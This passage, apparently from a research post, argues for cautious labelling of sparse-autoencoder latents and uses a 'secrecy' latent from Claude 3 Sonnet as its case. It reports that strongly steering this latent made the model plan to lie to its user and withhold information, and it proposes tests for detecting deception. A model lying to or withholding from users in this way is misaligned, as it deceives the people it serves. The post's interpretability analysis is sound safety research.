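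These figures look better than those from the survey of interneurons, but the tasks differed. Two people can both find "legal text" plausible even if one would have written "contracts" and the other "formal language". In a closer equivalent of the survey, many researchers would choose a name for each latent from the same list of broad and narrow names. DeFelipe and colleagues' merging test could then show which distinctions people can apply.

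### What the word "deception" adds

Labels that refer to mental states carry the same risk as the label "resting" for microglia. For example, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues listed a latent for secrecy or discreetness among the features related to deception.

They had two kinds of evidence for this. The passages that activated the latent most strongly were about keeping secrets or being discreet. And when they set the latent to five times its highest observed activation while the model reasoned in a scratchpad before replying, the model planned to lie to the user and withhold information.

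Calling the latent "deception" goes well beyond these results. Deceiving someone means believing one thing and trying to make them believe another. A latent that responds to text about secrecy could be active on spy novels, surprise parties and a doctor's promise of confidentiality, even when the model isn't deceiving anyone. The steering experiment is stronger evidence, because the model did plan to lie. But the steering was far stronger than anything in ordinary use, and steering a model strongly towards the topic of secrecy could lead it to write about keeping a secret, much as steering it towards the Golden Gate Bridge leads it to write about the bridge.

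Neither result shows that the latent is active when the model misleads a user about something ordinary, such as whether it has finished a task. Templeton and colleagues similarly warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A more direct test would compare false answers the model gives by mistake with false answers it gives to the same questions despite knowing the correct answer. If the latent were active only in the second case, the label "deception" would have much more support.

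The difference between types and states also matters when labelling latents. A latent's activity can change from one token to the next, so it could at most show that a model is in a certain state at that moment. Calling the model "deceptive" describes a lasting disposition, which would require evidence from many situations.

### A record for a label

The biologists' naming rules suggest a way to keep measurements separate from interpretation. Interpretability researchers could give each latent a neutral identifier and a short record, with any mental term listed as a candidate interpretation. The record for the secrecy latent, based only on the two results above, might look like this:

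| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 1M/268551 |
| Model | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Layer | Middle of the model |
| SAE | About 1 million latents; the study also trained SAEs with about 4 million and 34 million |
| Short name | Text about secrecy or discretion |
| Level of generality | Undecided until someone compares it with related latents in the wider SAEs |
| Tests passed | Strongest passages share a theme; a fivefold increase made the model plan to lie |
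| Known gaps | Recurrence with another seed; exceptions due to absorption; effect of removing it; activity during deception about other subjects |
| Candidate interpretation | Deception by the model |
| Earlier names | Secrecy or discreetness |

This format is an inference from biological precedent, not an established standard for feature labels. The identifier, level and earlier names follow Yuste and colleagues' proposal. The candidate interpretation follows the hemibrain team's treatment of SMP143 and SMP149. The format lists tests and gaps because names for microglia suggested functions that nobody had checked.

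The hemibrain team's preference for splitting also seems sensible for latents. Researchers can number every latent separately and record later merges in a lookup table. For monitoring, though, a single narrow latent can miss cases, so lumping is probably better.

The hemibrain names refer to neurons in a fixed set of images, whereas retraining an SAE replaces all of its latents. A lookup table between two SAEs would therefore need to show partial matches. Suvorikova and colleagues' method could supply these, but someone would have to update the table for every new SAE.

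A full record is also too long to use in conversation, and few people will remember "1M/268551". People will use the short name instead, and may keep using it long after the evidence has changed, as happened with "resting" microglia. A short name that describes what researchers measured is therefore safer. A reader who sees only "text about secrecy" is less likely to think that the model has been caught lying than one who sees only "deception".
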